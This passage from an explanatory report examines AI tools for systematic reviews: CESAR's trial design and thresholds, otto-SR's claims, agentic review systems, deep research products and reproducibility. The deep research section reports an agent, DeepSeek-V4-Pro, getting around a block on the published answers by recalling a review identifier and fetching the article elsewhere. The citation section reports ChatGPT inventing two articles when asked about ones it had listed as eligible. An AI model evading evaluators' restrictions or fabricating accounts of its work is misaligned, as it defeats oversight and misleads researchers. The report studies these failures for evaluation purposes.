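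Teams can also finish sooner without AI by dividing the records among more people. *Screenathon 2.0* describes an earlier event at which about 25 researchers screened more than 12,000 records in four days. Dividing the work reduces a review's calendar time but not the hours of work, so researchers have to state which of the two their trial measured.

More tests inside live projects are coming. Sightsavers' *Evaluating automation of systematic review processes with EPPI-Reviewer and Copilot 365* describes a plan to run manual and automated work side by side while updating an evidence gap map, a chart of where research on a topic exists and where it is missing. Cochrane's larger trial tests commercial products built for reviewers.

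### Cochrane's platform study

The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods, or CESAR, began with an open call that drew 48 proposals. Cochrane staff removed tools that didn't cover screening or data extraction, weren't ready for use, hadn't been evaluated or cost too much, which left 18. They scored these, giving double weight to alignment with RAISE and to the quality of the developers' evaluations. Seven volunteer advisers then considered nine of the tools, dropped two for lack of public evaluation studies and ranked the rest. The top two were Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and the other five are in reserve.

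Cochrane considered more than the scores when it chose the tools. In Gartlehner's slides, Nested Knowledge scored 8 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE and Laser AI scored 6, while four tools that Cochrane did not choose scored 7. Cochrane favoured tools that do both screening and extraction, so that authors wouldn't have to learn several new programs. It also gave lower priority to tools that depend on users writing their own instructions. The results will therefore apply to packaged products, and may not apply to a reviewer who pastes abstracts into a chatbot.

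CESAR's design comes from the adaptive platform trials that tested Covid-19 treatments. In such trials, several treatments share one control group, and researchers drop treatments that do badly and add new ones without starting again. In the CESAR protocol, Gartlehner and colleagues use AI tools as the treatments. The control is the conventional process, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently. The study compares this process with semi-automated and fully automated versions of three tasks: screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data.

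The tests take place in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The researchers use block randomisation, assigning tools at random within small groups of updates so that each tool gets a similar number. This prevents anyone from steering an easy review towards a favoured product. The updates are a convenience sample from teams that were available and willing, and these teams may be more comfortable with software than most.

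The researchers measure time from the start of a task to the verified output, including checking. They also measure how consistent the tools are and how usable people find them. They grade each error by its potential consequences. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, a moderate one might affect interpretation but not the conclusion, and an inconsequential difference would most likely affect neither.

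They will then trace how the errors affect the meta-analysis and the certainty of the evidence. This is the most valuable part of the design, because an error rate is a poor measure of harm. In the falls review, fifty wrong enrolment dates would leave the result unchanged, but one reversed sign in a large trial could change it from a benefit to no effect. According to Cochrane, nobody has measured these effects before.

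CESAR's small sample limits what it can prove. If the 15 updates are divided between two tools, each tool gets seven or eight. If one tool met every threshold in all eight, the formula in the previous section would give a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/8), or 69%, on the share of similar reviews in which it would do so. Gartlehner therefore describes the analysis as exploratory and descriptive. Contamination is also a risk, because the model may have seen the earlier version of the review being updated. The newly published studies are a fairer test, but an update may include only a handful.

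RTI International, which helped fund the *Annals* trial, has an institutional partnership with Nested Knowledge as well as the equity stake that Gartlehner disclosed. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust fund CESAR, and Cochrane pays both developers a minimum contribution for taking part. Fixed thresholds and blinded adjudicators are the obvious protection against bias towards either product, particularly in deciding whether an error is major or moderate.

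Cochrane hoped for interim analyses in mid-2026 and results towards the end of the year. In late November, its list of methods news still included no results.

### The stopping thresholds

CESAR drops a tool if its measured result is below a minimum, or if the result's confidence interval shows that the tool has little chance of reaching a higher target. The table gives the thresholds that Gartlehner presented on 27 April and the changes in a later version, from Flemyng's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (15 June 2026).

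| Measure | Minimum: drop the tool if its result is | Target: drop the tool if even the favourable end of its interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 90% (June: 92%) | below 98% (June: 97%) |
| Major errors in extraction | above 3% | above 2.5% (June: 2%) |
| Usability score | below 57 | below 75 |

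Both versions label the target column "upper limit" of the confidence interval. That makes sense for sensitivity, where the upper limit is the most optimistic estimate. For errors, the lower limit is the most optimistic estimate, and the table above assumes the researchers mean that one. The usability score comes from a standard questionnaire. The rule for it is to stop if the "threshold is not met", but it is unclear which of the two numbers applies.

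The target has more effect as the number of relevant studies grows. With 40 relevant studies, the researchers would keep a tool that missed five, because the 95% interval for its sensitivity would reach 95.8%, but remove one that missed six, whose upper limit would be 94.3%. If they pooled reviews with 400 relevant studies in total, they would remove a tool that missed about 30, a sensitivity of 92.5%. The 80% minimum therefore matters mainly in small samples, where the interval is too wide for the target to exclude any tool.

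The sensitivity thresholds come from Flemyng's survey of 92 people, so they reflect what people hope for. The minimum is the 25th percentile of the answers, meaning three-quarters of respondents expected more, and the target is the 75th percentile. For data extraction with AI, the typical answer was 95%. Gartlehner's slides give no source for the specificity thresholds. The limits on major errors draw on what reviewers achieved in the *Annals* trial, and the usability scores draw on a textbook of user research.

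### Would human reviewers pass?

The human and AI-assisted processes in the *Annals* trial would both fail CESAR's test for extraction sensitivity. The people found 86.5% of items and the AI-assisted process found 89.4%, both below the minimum of 90%. The upper ends of their intervals, 87.3% and 90.1%, were also well below the target of 98%. CESAR's June version raises the minimum and lowers the target, but neither process would meet either threshold.

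This comparison assumes that sensitivity means the same thing in both studies. Neither version of the thresholds defines it for extraction, and the survey slides label the screening figures "recall" but don't name a measure for extraction, so respondents may have been thinking of overall accuracy. Gartlehner leads both studies, so the definitions are probably close. Even if the thresholds referred to accuracy, people's accuracy of 89.0% would fall just short of the 90% minimum.

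Both processes meet the April version's target for major errors. People made them in 2.7% of items and the AI-assisted process in 2.5%, both under 3%, and the lower ends of their intervals, 2.4% and 2.2%, are under 2.5%. In June the target fell to 2%, which both processes would miss. An auditor of CESAR would need to know which version applied at the interim analysis, because the change could decide whether a tool stays.

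Single human screeners in the crowd trial had a sensitivity of 86.6%, with an upper limit of 91.2%, so they would also have to be removed from screening. Pairs of screeners would pass comfortably.

CESAR misleadingly calls its targets "non-inferiority margins". In a drug trial, a non-inferiority margin is the largest acceptable shortfall against the existing treatment. A review trial could similarly require that the percentage of items a tool finds be at most two points lower than the percentage people find in the same studies. CESAR's targets are fixed levels, so a tool can do better than people do on the same studies and still be dropped as inferior.

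### Better than people, or good enough?

Reviewers have not settled whether the thresholds should require AI to match current practice or to meet an independent standard of quality.

The argument for current practice is that a review team has to choose among the methods available to it. If people without AI find 86.5% of items and people with AI find 89.4%, rejecting the AI for falling short of a 90% minimum leaves more omissions in the review and adds 41 minutes per study. The delay also does harm, because clinicians keep using an outdated review until the new one appears. RAISE tends to support this argument. In the version of its table that Cochrane reproduces, a tool that needs validation may be used if its performance is adequate, and the example given of adequate performance is "comparable to human performance".

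One argument for an independent standard is that "human performance" is loosely defined. It could mean two experienced reviewers or one tired volunteer, so a developer who can choose the comparator can make almost any tool look good. Standards can also slip over time. If each new tool is allowed to be two points worse than the one it replaces, performance can fall by ten points over five replacements without anyone breaking the rule. Comparing every tool with the same human process, as CESAR does, prevents this only while teams still do enough work by hand to supply the comparison.

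A tool's errors also spread further than a person's. A reviewer who habitually confuses standard errors with standard deviations affects only their own projects, but a popular product that does so puts the same mistake into hundreds of reviews. A guideline panel that compares several of those reviews will find that they agree. An average error rate that is tolerable for people may therefore be too high for widely used software.

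Users already seem to expect more of AI than of people. Flemyng's respondents typically expected searches to achieve 70% to 72.5% precision when done by people alone and 75% to 80% with AI. They also required that AI errors not affect a review's findings, a condition nobody imposes on human reviewers.

An overseer can use both positions because they apply to different decisions. Whether a team should adopt a tool this year depends on how it compares with the people who would otherwise do the work, on the same studies and against the same reference standard. A fixed threshold is better suited to deciding whether the resulting review is reliable enough for its purpose, and it should then apply to the human process too. If CESAR's human reviewers fall below 90%, it would make sense to question the threshold or improve human extraction, since dropping only the AI tools would not make the reviews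 more accurate.

For either purpose, a limit based on major errors would be better than one based on sensitivity, because sensitivity gives a missing funding source the same weight as a missing main outcome. In the *Annals* trial, only about a quarter of the errors were major, and the two processes differed little on those.

### Results about old models

*AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* links to the registration file for the *Annals* trial, which is dated February 2023. The journal published the results in December 2025. The team used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between November 2023 and June 2024, so the newest was about 18 months old when the article appeared. The headline accuracy of 91.0% combines the three versions, so it doesn't describe any one of them.

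Smaller tests appear sooner after a model's release. In July 2025, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak posted *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, whose benchmark included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, both released earlier that year. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, tested models that were only a few months old, but on 384 fields from one orthopaedic review (48 for each of eight studies). The *Annals* trial covered 9,341 items from six reviews.

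Sometimes readers can't tell which model a study tested. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro through their public web interfaces and did not control the exact versions or settings. A developer can change the model behind such an interface at any time.

Current models are much more capable than those in the *Annals* trial and probably extract data better, but reviews that use them won't necessarily match older results. In the software engineering tests, newer models were stricter than older ones and found fewer of the relevant papers. People may also check less carefully once a tool is usually right.

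CESAR's adaptive design addresses part of this problem by letting the researchers replace a weak tool with one from the reserve list. They keep the same protocol, review teams and human comparison, which saves the months it would take to set up a new study. But a tool that joins late starts with no data and works on different updates from the earlier tools. If those updates are easier, the tool will look better than it is, so the researchers have to compare it with people working on the same updates.

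The design doesn't help if a vendor replaces the language model inside a product halfway through the trial. The researchers would then have to either treat the product as a new tool, with even fewer updates behind each result, or combine results from two models under one name. To be useful to later review teams, CESAR's reports will need to give the model version for each result, and a team that buys the product will need to check whether it still runs that version.

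## Can AI redo a whole review and write its summary?

CESAR tests AI on one task at a time, but other developers have tried to automate most of a review at once. The best-known attempt is otto-SR, which Christian Cao and colleagues described in the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. In the original abstract, which Gary Price reposted in *Research Article (preprint)* (Price, 2025), they reported that otto-SR had repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. They estimated that this would have taken people about 12 work-years.

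### How otto-SR works

The otto-SR developers' promotional page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes a workflow that begins after the search. A user uploads a file of citations, and Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the articles' PDFs into structured text. GPT-4.1 then screens the abstracts and full texts, and another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, extracts the data. All three models date from early 2025.

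The system doesn't write or run the search, although the original abstract described a workflow "from initial search to analysis". Justin Clark of Bond University objected in a *Nature* news story, which Price (2025) excerpted, that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review" and leaves people to design the review, search, assess risk of bias, analyse the data and write up the results. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) compared six review tools and also found no search or writing step in otto-SR, but they credited it with assessing risk of bias and running the meta-analysis in standard statistical software.

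### The comparison with people

The team tested screening on 32,357 records from five reviews. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for people, and both had a specificity of about 98%. At those rates, otto-SR would miss about one of the 40 relevant studies in the falls review, and people would miss about seven.

A sensitivity of 81.7% is surprisingly low for what the original abstract calls a "dual human" workflow. In the crowd trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, even volunteers screening alone found 86.6% of relevant studies, and pairs found 97.5%. How pairs settle disagreements may partly explain the gap. Pairs in the crowd trial seem to have kept a record if either screener wanted it, whereas reviewers who discuss a conflict can talk each other out of a correct inclusion.

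The reference standard, which was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts, also put the human comparators at a disadvantage. They were graduate-level researchers applying other people's criteria, as were the three researchers who did badly in the Cochrane screening test by Sanghera and colleagues. The 15-point gap is good evidence that otto-SR reproduces a review team's decisions better than outsiders do, but it can't show that otto-SR is better than the original team, whose decisions count as correct by definition.

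The team tested data extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. otto-SR was 93.1% accurate, against 79.7% for people. The reference standard was better here because adjudicators re-examined the original reviewers' data without knowing where each answer came from. But the test covered only about nine items per study, compared with 148 in the *Annals* trial, where people working without AI reached 89.0%. Lin and Yeh also point out that the otto-SR team used a language model to judge answers, and a model may grade another model's mistakes too leniently.

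### Fifty extra studies

For the 12 Cochrane reviews, which made up one issue of the Cochrane Library, the team ran otto-SR on 146,276 records and ended up with 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. The models can't have memorised the extra studies from the published reviews, because those reviews don't include them.

Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original authors finished searching, which would show that a review is out of date rather than that its team overlooked something. Neither version of the preprint's abstract gives separate totals for newer and older studies. The first version reports a median of 2.0 studies per review "likely missed by the original authors", with the middle half of reviews ranging from 1 to 6.5. By the usual way of calculating quartiles, the counts for the 12 reviews must add up to at least 39. If the preprint's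 team meant "missed" literally, most of the extra studies were oversights. But the revised abstract drops the phrase and reports only the totals of 114 and 64.

The developers' figures don't quite agree. On another promotional page, Cao (2025) reports that otto-SR identified all 64 of the original studies and 54 additional ones, for a total of 118. In the abstracts, the median number of incorrect exclusions per review is 0 and the upper quartile is 0.25, which is possible only if otto-SR incorrectly excluded at least one study from at least three of the 12 reviews. It may have found 60 of the original studies and 54 new ones, for a total of 114, but this is a guess.

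### What changed between the abstracts

The team has described the same experiment in three ways.

| | Original preprint, June 2025 | Conference abstract, May 2026 | Revised preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whole workflow, "from initial search to analysis" | Screening and data extraction | Screening, data extraction and risk of bias |
| Speed | 12 reviews in two days | 12 reviews in two days | "Rapidly" |
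| Performance | "Superhuman" | "Superhuman" | "High" |
| Human role in the 12 reviews | None mentioned; models work "autonomously" | None mentioned | Two people reviewed discrepancies and verified the data behind the meta-analyses |

The last row matters most for oversight. In all three versions, the new meta-analyses produced statistically significant results in two reviews where the original analyses had none, and removed significance in a third. Readers of the original abstract or Cao's conference abstract would conclude that the models had done this alone. According to the revised abstract, two people checked the screening and extraction outputs before anyone used them. The experiment therefore supports using AI with two human checkers to update a review.

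It provides less support for using otto-SR on a new question. People repeating a published review can compare the model's decisions with the original ones and concentrate on the differences. A new review has no earlier decisions to compare against, so the team would have to check everything or accept some outputs unchecked.

Outsiders can't easily test the system either. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes it as unreleased as of 2026, and the page's compiler could not assess the tool without access. The project also has ties to the people who write review standards. Its promotional page lists among the key contributors David Moher, the researcher who urged the National Academies to write standards for AI.

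### Systems that also search and write

Newer systems cover the steps that otto-SR leaves out. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes agents that write a search strategy, retrieve and screen papers, extract data and run a meta-analysis. *LUMEN* (2026) uses 11 agents to take a review from searching four databases to drafting a manuscript. Two models from different companies screen each abstract, and a third settles disagreements, leaning towards inclusion.

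Lin and Yeh's own system, meta-pipe, has ten stages and five points where a person must make a decision. It copies the statistical results into the manuscript directly from the analysis files, so the language model cannot invent them. But by default it searches only PubMed and Scopus, which Lin and Yeh acknowledge falls short of Cochrane's requirements. They have not yet tested how accurate the system is.

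Developers have run some such tests, with mixed results. *MetaSyn* (2026) uses meta-analyses published in Nature Portfolio journals, with 86 in its test set. One system tested on these found only 45.4% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, even though 96.2% of its screening decisions were correct. Accuracy is a poor measure of screening when few records are relevant, because a system can miss many of the relevant ones and still be right about most records.

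*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a different failure, in which a correct number is separated from its context. If a model extracts a trial's fall rate at six months and the analysis treats it as the rate at twelve months, each step may look fine by itself. The system keeps every result linked to its study, comparison, population, outcome and time point. On seven meta-analyses, it reached an F₁ score of 77%, almost ten points above the best alternative.

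### How losses accumulate

When a review passes through several steps, its overall sensitivity is the product of the sensitivities at each step:

S = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

For the agent described earlier, with three steps at 95%, multiplying the sensitivities gives 0.95³, or about 86%. This is exact if each step's sensitivity was measured on the studies the previous step kept. Developers often test each step on a complete set of studies instead. Overall sensitivity can then be anywhere between 85%, if each step misses a different 5% of the studies, and 95%, if all three miss the same 5%.

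Lin and Yeh calculate that ten stages at 95% accuracy would give only 60% accuracy overall, but explain that this overstates the problem. People correct some errors, and the statistical software doesn't make a language model's mistakes. Errors also have different effects, since a screening error removes a study while an extraction error leaves it in the review with a wrong number.

The published figures for otto-SR can be multiplied in the same way. A relevant study has a 96.7% chance of passing the screen, and each data item then has a 93.1% chance of being correct, so about 90% of the items that should reach the analysis are included and correct. If the search had already missed 5% of the studies, the figure would be 86%. For the falls review, that means about 34 of the 40 trials would contribute a correct main result. Two people verifying the finished table could correct the wrong numbers,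 but they would not see the trials lost during searching and screening.

### When a missed study changes the result

Whether a missed study matters depends on its weight in the meta-analysis and how far its result is from the average. Let h be the study's share of the total weight, y its result and θ the combined estimate from all the studies. If the weights of the other studies stay the same, leaving it out shifts the estimate by

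h(θ − y) / (1 − h)

A missed study whose result equals the average causes no shift, though the estimate becomes less certain.

Suppose that exercise reduces the risk of falling by 18% across the 40 trials, all weighted equally. (Reviewers average the logarithms of the trials' risk ratios. A risk ratio is the risk with exercise divided by the risk without it.) If the team misses one trial that found no benefit, the estimated reduction barely rises, from 18% to 18.4%. If it misses six such trials, the estimate rises to 21%. In a review of only five trials, missing one such trial would raise the estimate from 18% to 22%. The original 12 Cochrane reviews averaged about five studies each, so it isn't surprising that 50 more studies changed some of their results.

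A review's overall size can also be misleading. If only three of the 40 falls trials recorded fractures, missing one of those three would barely affect the estimate for falls but would remove a third of the studies on fractures.

A result can gain or lose statistical significance when the estimate has barely moved, or stay significant when it has moved a lot. Suppose a review estimates a risk ratio of 0.90 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.002. The result is not significant because the interval includes 1, which means no effect. A few more trials might narrow the interval to 0.82 to 0.998, making the result significant, although the estimate is the same and no doctor should act differently. The otto-SR abstracts report that significance changed in three reviews but not how far the estimates moved. Readers need the estimates and intervals from before and after to know whether those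 changes matter to patients.

### Why a summary is not a synthesis

Thomas and Hair devote a slide in their RAISE presentation to the sentence "Summarisation is not synthesis". Two trials of unequal size and quality show the difference most clearly.

In a small falls trial, 10 of 50 people in the exercise group fell, compared with 20 of 50 in the control group (risk ratio 0.50). Staff knew which group the next participant would join, so they could have steered fitter people into the classes. In a large, well-run trial, 384 of 1,000 in the exercise group fell, compared with 400 of 1,000 in the control group (risk ratio 0.96).

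A language model asked to summarise these trials might write that one found exercise halved the risk of falling and another found little effect, so the evidence is mixed. Both statements about the trials are accurate, but the summary gives them equal weight. Under the weighting formula given earlier, the small trial gets less than 3% of the weight. The combined risk ratio is 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.05), so the trials provide little evidence that exercise helps.

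Even this calculation depends on the choice of formula. A common variant that allows for real differences between studies gives the small trial 37% of the weight and changes the risk ratio to 0.75, with an interval of 0.41 to 1.40. Neither formula accounts for how well staff ran the trials. If the large trial had been the flawed one, the first formula would still have given it 97% of the weight. Someone has to decide whether the trials are similar enough to combine, which method suits them, and whether the small trial belongs in the main analysis. A summary of the two abstracts can read well even if no one has made these decisions.

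### AI-written drafts

Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, tested AI screening and writing by repeating two published reviews on liver disease. One was about the drug carvedilol in cirrhosis and the other about anticoagulants for clots in the portal vein. Screening sensitivity was 93% (confidence interval 66% to 100%) for the first review and 86% (65% to 97%) for the second. These figures are consistent with finding about 13 of 14 relevant records in the first and 19 of 22 in the second.

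The team estimated that screening the carvedilol records by hand would take 62 hours, compared with three for the model. But the team assumed about 3.5 minutes per record and counted the duplicates. At the 30 seconds per record that Scotti and colleagues assume, manual screening would take nine hours.

The researchers then had a model use the included articles to write ten manuscripts on each topic. Another model scored the manuscripts against the PRISMA checklist, and its scores on ten of them closely matched a human reviewer's.

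| Part of the manuscript | Carvedilol | Anticoagulants |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 100% | 100% |
| Introduction | 91% | 91% |
| Methods | 74% | 80% |
| Results | 68% | 75% |
| Abstract | 59% | 55% |
| Discussion | 52% | 65% |
| Other (funding, conflicts of interest, data availability) | 28% | 16% |

The model did best on the parts that depend least on the studies' data. In the results sections, it misreported sample sizes, effects and confidence intervals, left out important outcomes and sometimes invented findings. It then interpreted these errors as real results in the discussion sections. Processing the articles' tables and figures separately didn't help. A draft with a perfect PRISMA score could still be incorrect.

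Zou and colleagues used models hosted by their university and did not test the leading public ones, so better models may make fewer of these mistakes. For now, it may be more promising to have AI prepare the data and people do the writing. *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a *Nature* article, proposes that AI build a shared database of all malaria treatment studies, which people would verify. Teams reviewing treatments for children and for adults could then both use it, instead of each screening studies and extracting data separately.

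### Deep research products

"Deep research" products take a question, search the web for several minutes and return a report with references. The reports can be very persuasive. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* describes a test in which four such tools wrote a complete review about detecting general disease from the eye. According to *Deep Research Agents*, non-experts could hardly distinguish the best draft, written by OpenAI's tool, from a person's. But the tools did not consistently include the field's landmark papers, so the researchers had to supply a list of them.

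Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran a much larger test. They turned the objectives of Cochrane reviews into questions and compared the AI's answers with the reviewers' conclusions. For the main test they used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. They also blocked the published reviews, web pages containing the word "Cochrane", and search results newer than the review, so the models had to work from the underlying studies.

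The researchers split every conclusion into single facts. Sensitivity was the share of the Cochrane authors' facts that the AI's answer covered. Precision was the share of the AI's facts that the review supported, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicted. An answer with ten facts, six of them supported and one contradicted, would have a precision of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

The best of the eight systems in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F₁ score of 0.337. It scored 0.508 with the block removed, so much of its apparent skill without the block came from finding the published answer. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the block in place. Agents can find ways around such a block. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced one review's identifier from memory and used it to fetch the article from another database. The researchers then closed that loophole.

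These scores are hard to judge because no second team of experts answered the same questions without seeing the Cochrane reviews. Two competent teams might emphasise different facts. The two doctors who labelled facts for precision agreed only 69% of the time. Blocking every page that mentions Cochrane could also hide a trial report that cites a Cochrane review, although a manual check suggested that only about 7% of the blocked material was harmless.

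The contradictions are more worrying than the low scores. Depending on the system and the setting, 45% to 84% of the AI's conclusions contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one fact. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the agents' work and found that the agents had synthesised evidence badly in 18, such as by treating very uncertain evidence as firm or giving an effect size that appeared in none of the sources. Only six logs showed problems finding or choosing sources.

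Products that the public and doctors already use had the same problem, even though they could access the published review. At least one contradiction appeared in 51% of answers from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, 56% from Google AI Overview and 59% from Google AI Mode. Newer studies might justify a few of these contradictions, but Jung and colleagues cite research showing that most Cochrane conclusions stay stable. When a good review exists, reading it is safer than relying on an AI summary of it.

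### Invented and misread citations

In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, researchers gave ChatGPT's deep research mode the same PubMed search on AI in dental implants that people had run manually. It retrieved 114 articles, compared with 124 in the manual search. It then reported 13 eligible articles but listed only 11. When the researchers asked about the other two, it invented them.

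How often models invent references depends on the topic and the length of the list. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references in six short literature reviews. The rate was 1 in 35 for a general review of major depression and 11 in 24 for a specialised review of binge eating disorder. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology test, no tool invented a reference when asked for up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references, all of them after the eleventh. A systematic review usually needs far more than ten references. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence invented references.

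Some of these references end up in published articles. Nature (2026) describes how Cabanac, a researcher at the University of Toulouse, found a citation of his own work that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the citation named the wrong journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint.

Software can catch many invented references by looking up each identifier, but this check doesn't catch cases where the model has misread a real article. Jung and colleagues found that models often reversed the direction of a treatment's effect, and a reversed claim can still have a valid citation. To find such an error, someone has to open the article and compare its result with the sentence that cites it.

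## Does an AI-run review give the same result twice?

Most of the tests described so far ran each AI system only once, so they can't show whether it would make the same decisions on a second run.

People call a review "reproducible" in three different senses:

1. The same system gives the same output when someone repeats the request.
2. Another team can follow the published report and get the same result.
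3. Teams working independently on the same question reach the same conclusion.

A system can be consistent in one sense but not in another. A model that always rejects trials in sheltered housing repeats its own output, but independent reviewers of the same question would include those trials. A keyword search may return the same records every time one team runs it, but other teams can't reproduce it because the first team didn't report its date limits.

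### How often human reviews repeat

Published keyword searches are often hard to reproduce, even though they should be the easiest part of a review to repeat, since anyone can paste the query into the same database. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, examined 453 database searches from a random sample of 100 reviews. Only 22 searches (4.9%) were reported with all six of the PRISMA-S details that the team examined, such as the exact date and any limits. The team could repeat 47 searches (10.4%) to within 10% of the original number of records. Only one review passed both tests for every database it searched.

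The 10.4% mostly reflects poor reporting. The team could compare record counts for only 88 searches. Most of the others were missing the query or the number of records, or were described so loosely that an expert had to fill in the gaps. Of the 88, 47 (53%) came within 10% of the original count, and six differed from it by more than 1,000%. Even a matching count is weak evidence, because the team didn't check whether the same records came back. Nearly all the reviews date from 2021, the year PRISMA-S appeared, so newer ones may do better.

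Repeating a search can give different results even when the original review is fully reported. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, chose ten reviews with unusually full reports and had experts repeat them without seeing the original results. Two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, reran the searches. Across the 43 searches that could be compared, the number of results differed from the original by more than 10% in 58% of searches for one specialist and 49% for the other. The specialists' counts differed from each other by more than 10% in 31% of searches.

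Two other researchers then selected studies, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review. In eight of the ten, the estimate or the width of its confidence interval changed by more than 10%. After the team corrected its own mistakes, five still differed, but none had changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. This is reassuring, but ten reviews is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the proportion with such a change extends from 0% to 28%. The researchers also started from the articles that the original reviewers had cited, so they didn't test what happens when a different search or first screen misses a study.

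In *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021) repeated the screening on a quarter of the records from one review. They included 17 articles, 13 of which were in the original review, and left out four that the original had included.

Teams that plan their reviews separately differ far more. In *The art and science of study identification*, Rosen and Suhami (2016) compared two reviews on protecting children from tobacco smoke that appeared a week apart. One included 57 studies and the other, which Rosen led, included 30, with only 26 in common. Much of the difference was deliberate, since 23 of the 35 unshared studies fell outside the other review's scope or lacked the outcomes or data it required. Search methods and vaguely described studies accounted for seven more, and in two cases the teams read the same criterion differently.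 *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* also found little overlap, with roughly two-thirds of the articles in matched reviews appearing in only one of the pair.

Two review teams can reach different conclusions from the same data. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes a project in which two leading centres, given the same aims, analysed the same patient data from 17 trials of a bone-growth protein used in spinal surgery. The University of York team pooled all surgical techniques and found that the protein made the bones 14% more likely to fuse (95% confidence interval 3% to 25%). The team at Oregon Health & Science University analysed two techniques separately and found increases of 5% and 16%, neither statistically significant. The estimates are close, but dividing the trials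 left too few patients in each group to rule out chance. York concluded that the protein improves fusion, while Oregon concluded that it has no proven advantage over a bone graft.

Expert teams don't match earlier reviews exactly, so it would be unfair to expect an AI system to do so. But many of the differences between expert teams' reviews came from choices that the authors could have reported more fully, whereas an AI system can give different results even when the reporting is complete.

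### Repeating the same request

A language model asked for the same search query several times will often write different ones. Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, gave each request to five hosted models five or ten times and found the results too variable to rely on. They also tried to repeat an influential 2023 experiment with ChatGPT, in which a prompt that built the query in stages had found 52% of the relevant studies in one dataset. With nearly the same prompt, their models found between 2% and 13%. The 2023 team had also reported sensitivity ranging from 0 to 100% on some topics.

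A formal review doesn't need the model to write the same query twice, because a librarian can correct the query and the team can publish it. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) explains that reviewers use Boolean queries partly so that others can verify the search.

A chat tool that returns articles directly leaves no search query to publish. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, several librarians entered the same requests into each of six tools in August and September 2024. The chance that a given librarian would see a given real article that the tool had supplied to at least one of them was 87% for OpenEvidence, 63% for Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 32% for Copilot, 24% for Gemini and 21% for ChatGPT. If five people used a tool and no two saw the same article, the figure would be 20%, so the lowest results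 are close to no agreement. The librarians used a mixture of versions, all now out of date.

Data extraction is more consistent because the article limits what the model can answer. In May 2024, Jensen and colleagues had two people use separate accounts to ask ChatGPT-4o the same 22 questions about 11 trials on exercise and falls. The two sessions agreed on 94.1% of items. Agreement was 98.2% when the article reported the information and 77.2% when it didn't, because the model sometimes invented an answer instead of reporting that the information was missing. Agreement on outcomes, the data that go into the meta-analysis, was only 78.7%.

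These percentages measure agreement between grades, not between the answers themselves. Each person graded the answers from one session on a five-point scale from completely correct to false, and the researchers compared the grades. Two different invented numbers would count as agreement because both would be graded "false". Identical answers could also count as disagreement if two people graded them differently.

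Screening is harder to judge because the usual measures can hide differences between runs. Suppose a model screens the 10,000 records in the falls review twice. Each run finds 38 of the 40 relevant studies, but the first misses trials 7 and 19, and the second misses trials 3 and 31. Sensitivity is 95% both times. If the runs agree on every other record, they agree on 9,996 out of 10,000, or 99.96%. But only 36 relevant studies appear in both, so the published review would depend on which run the team used.

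The results of the meta-analysis could differ too. This example again assumes that the 40 trials have equal weight and together show an 18% reduction in the risk of falling. If trials 7 and 19 found no benefit, the first run gives a reduction of 18.9%. If trials 3 and 31 found that exercise halved the risk, the second run gives 15.8%. Neither figure would change the advice, but with only ten trials, the two runs would give reductions of 22% and 7%.

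*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* reports a March 2026 test in which GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice for a broad review of how people interpret each other's gaze. Both runs used the same instructions and the same files of about 100 records. Each run found about 83% of the 316 studies that people later confirmed as eligible. The runs agreed on 91.7% of all records, but 29 of the 94 records they disagreed on were eligible studies that only one run had kept.

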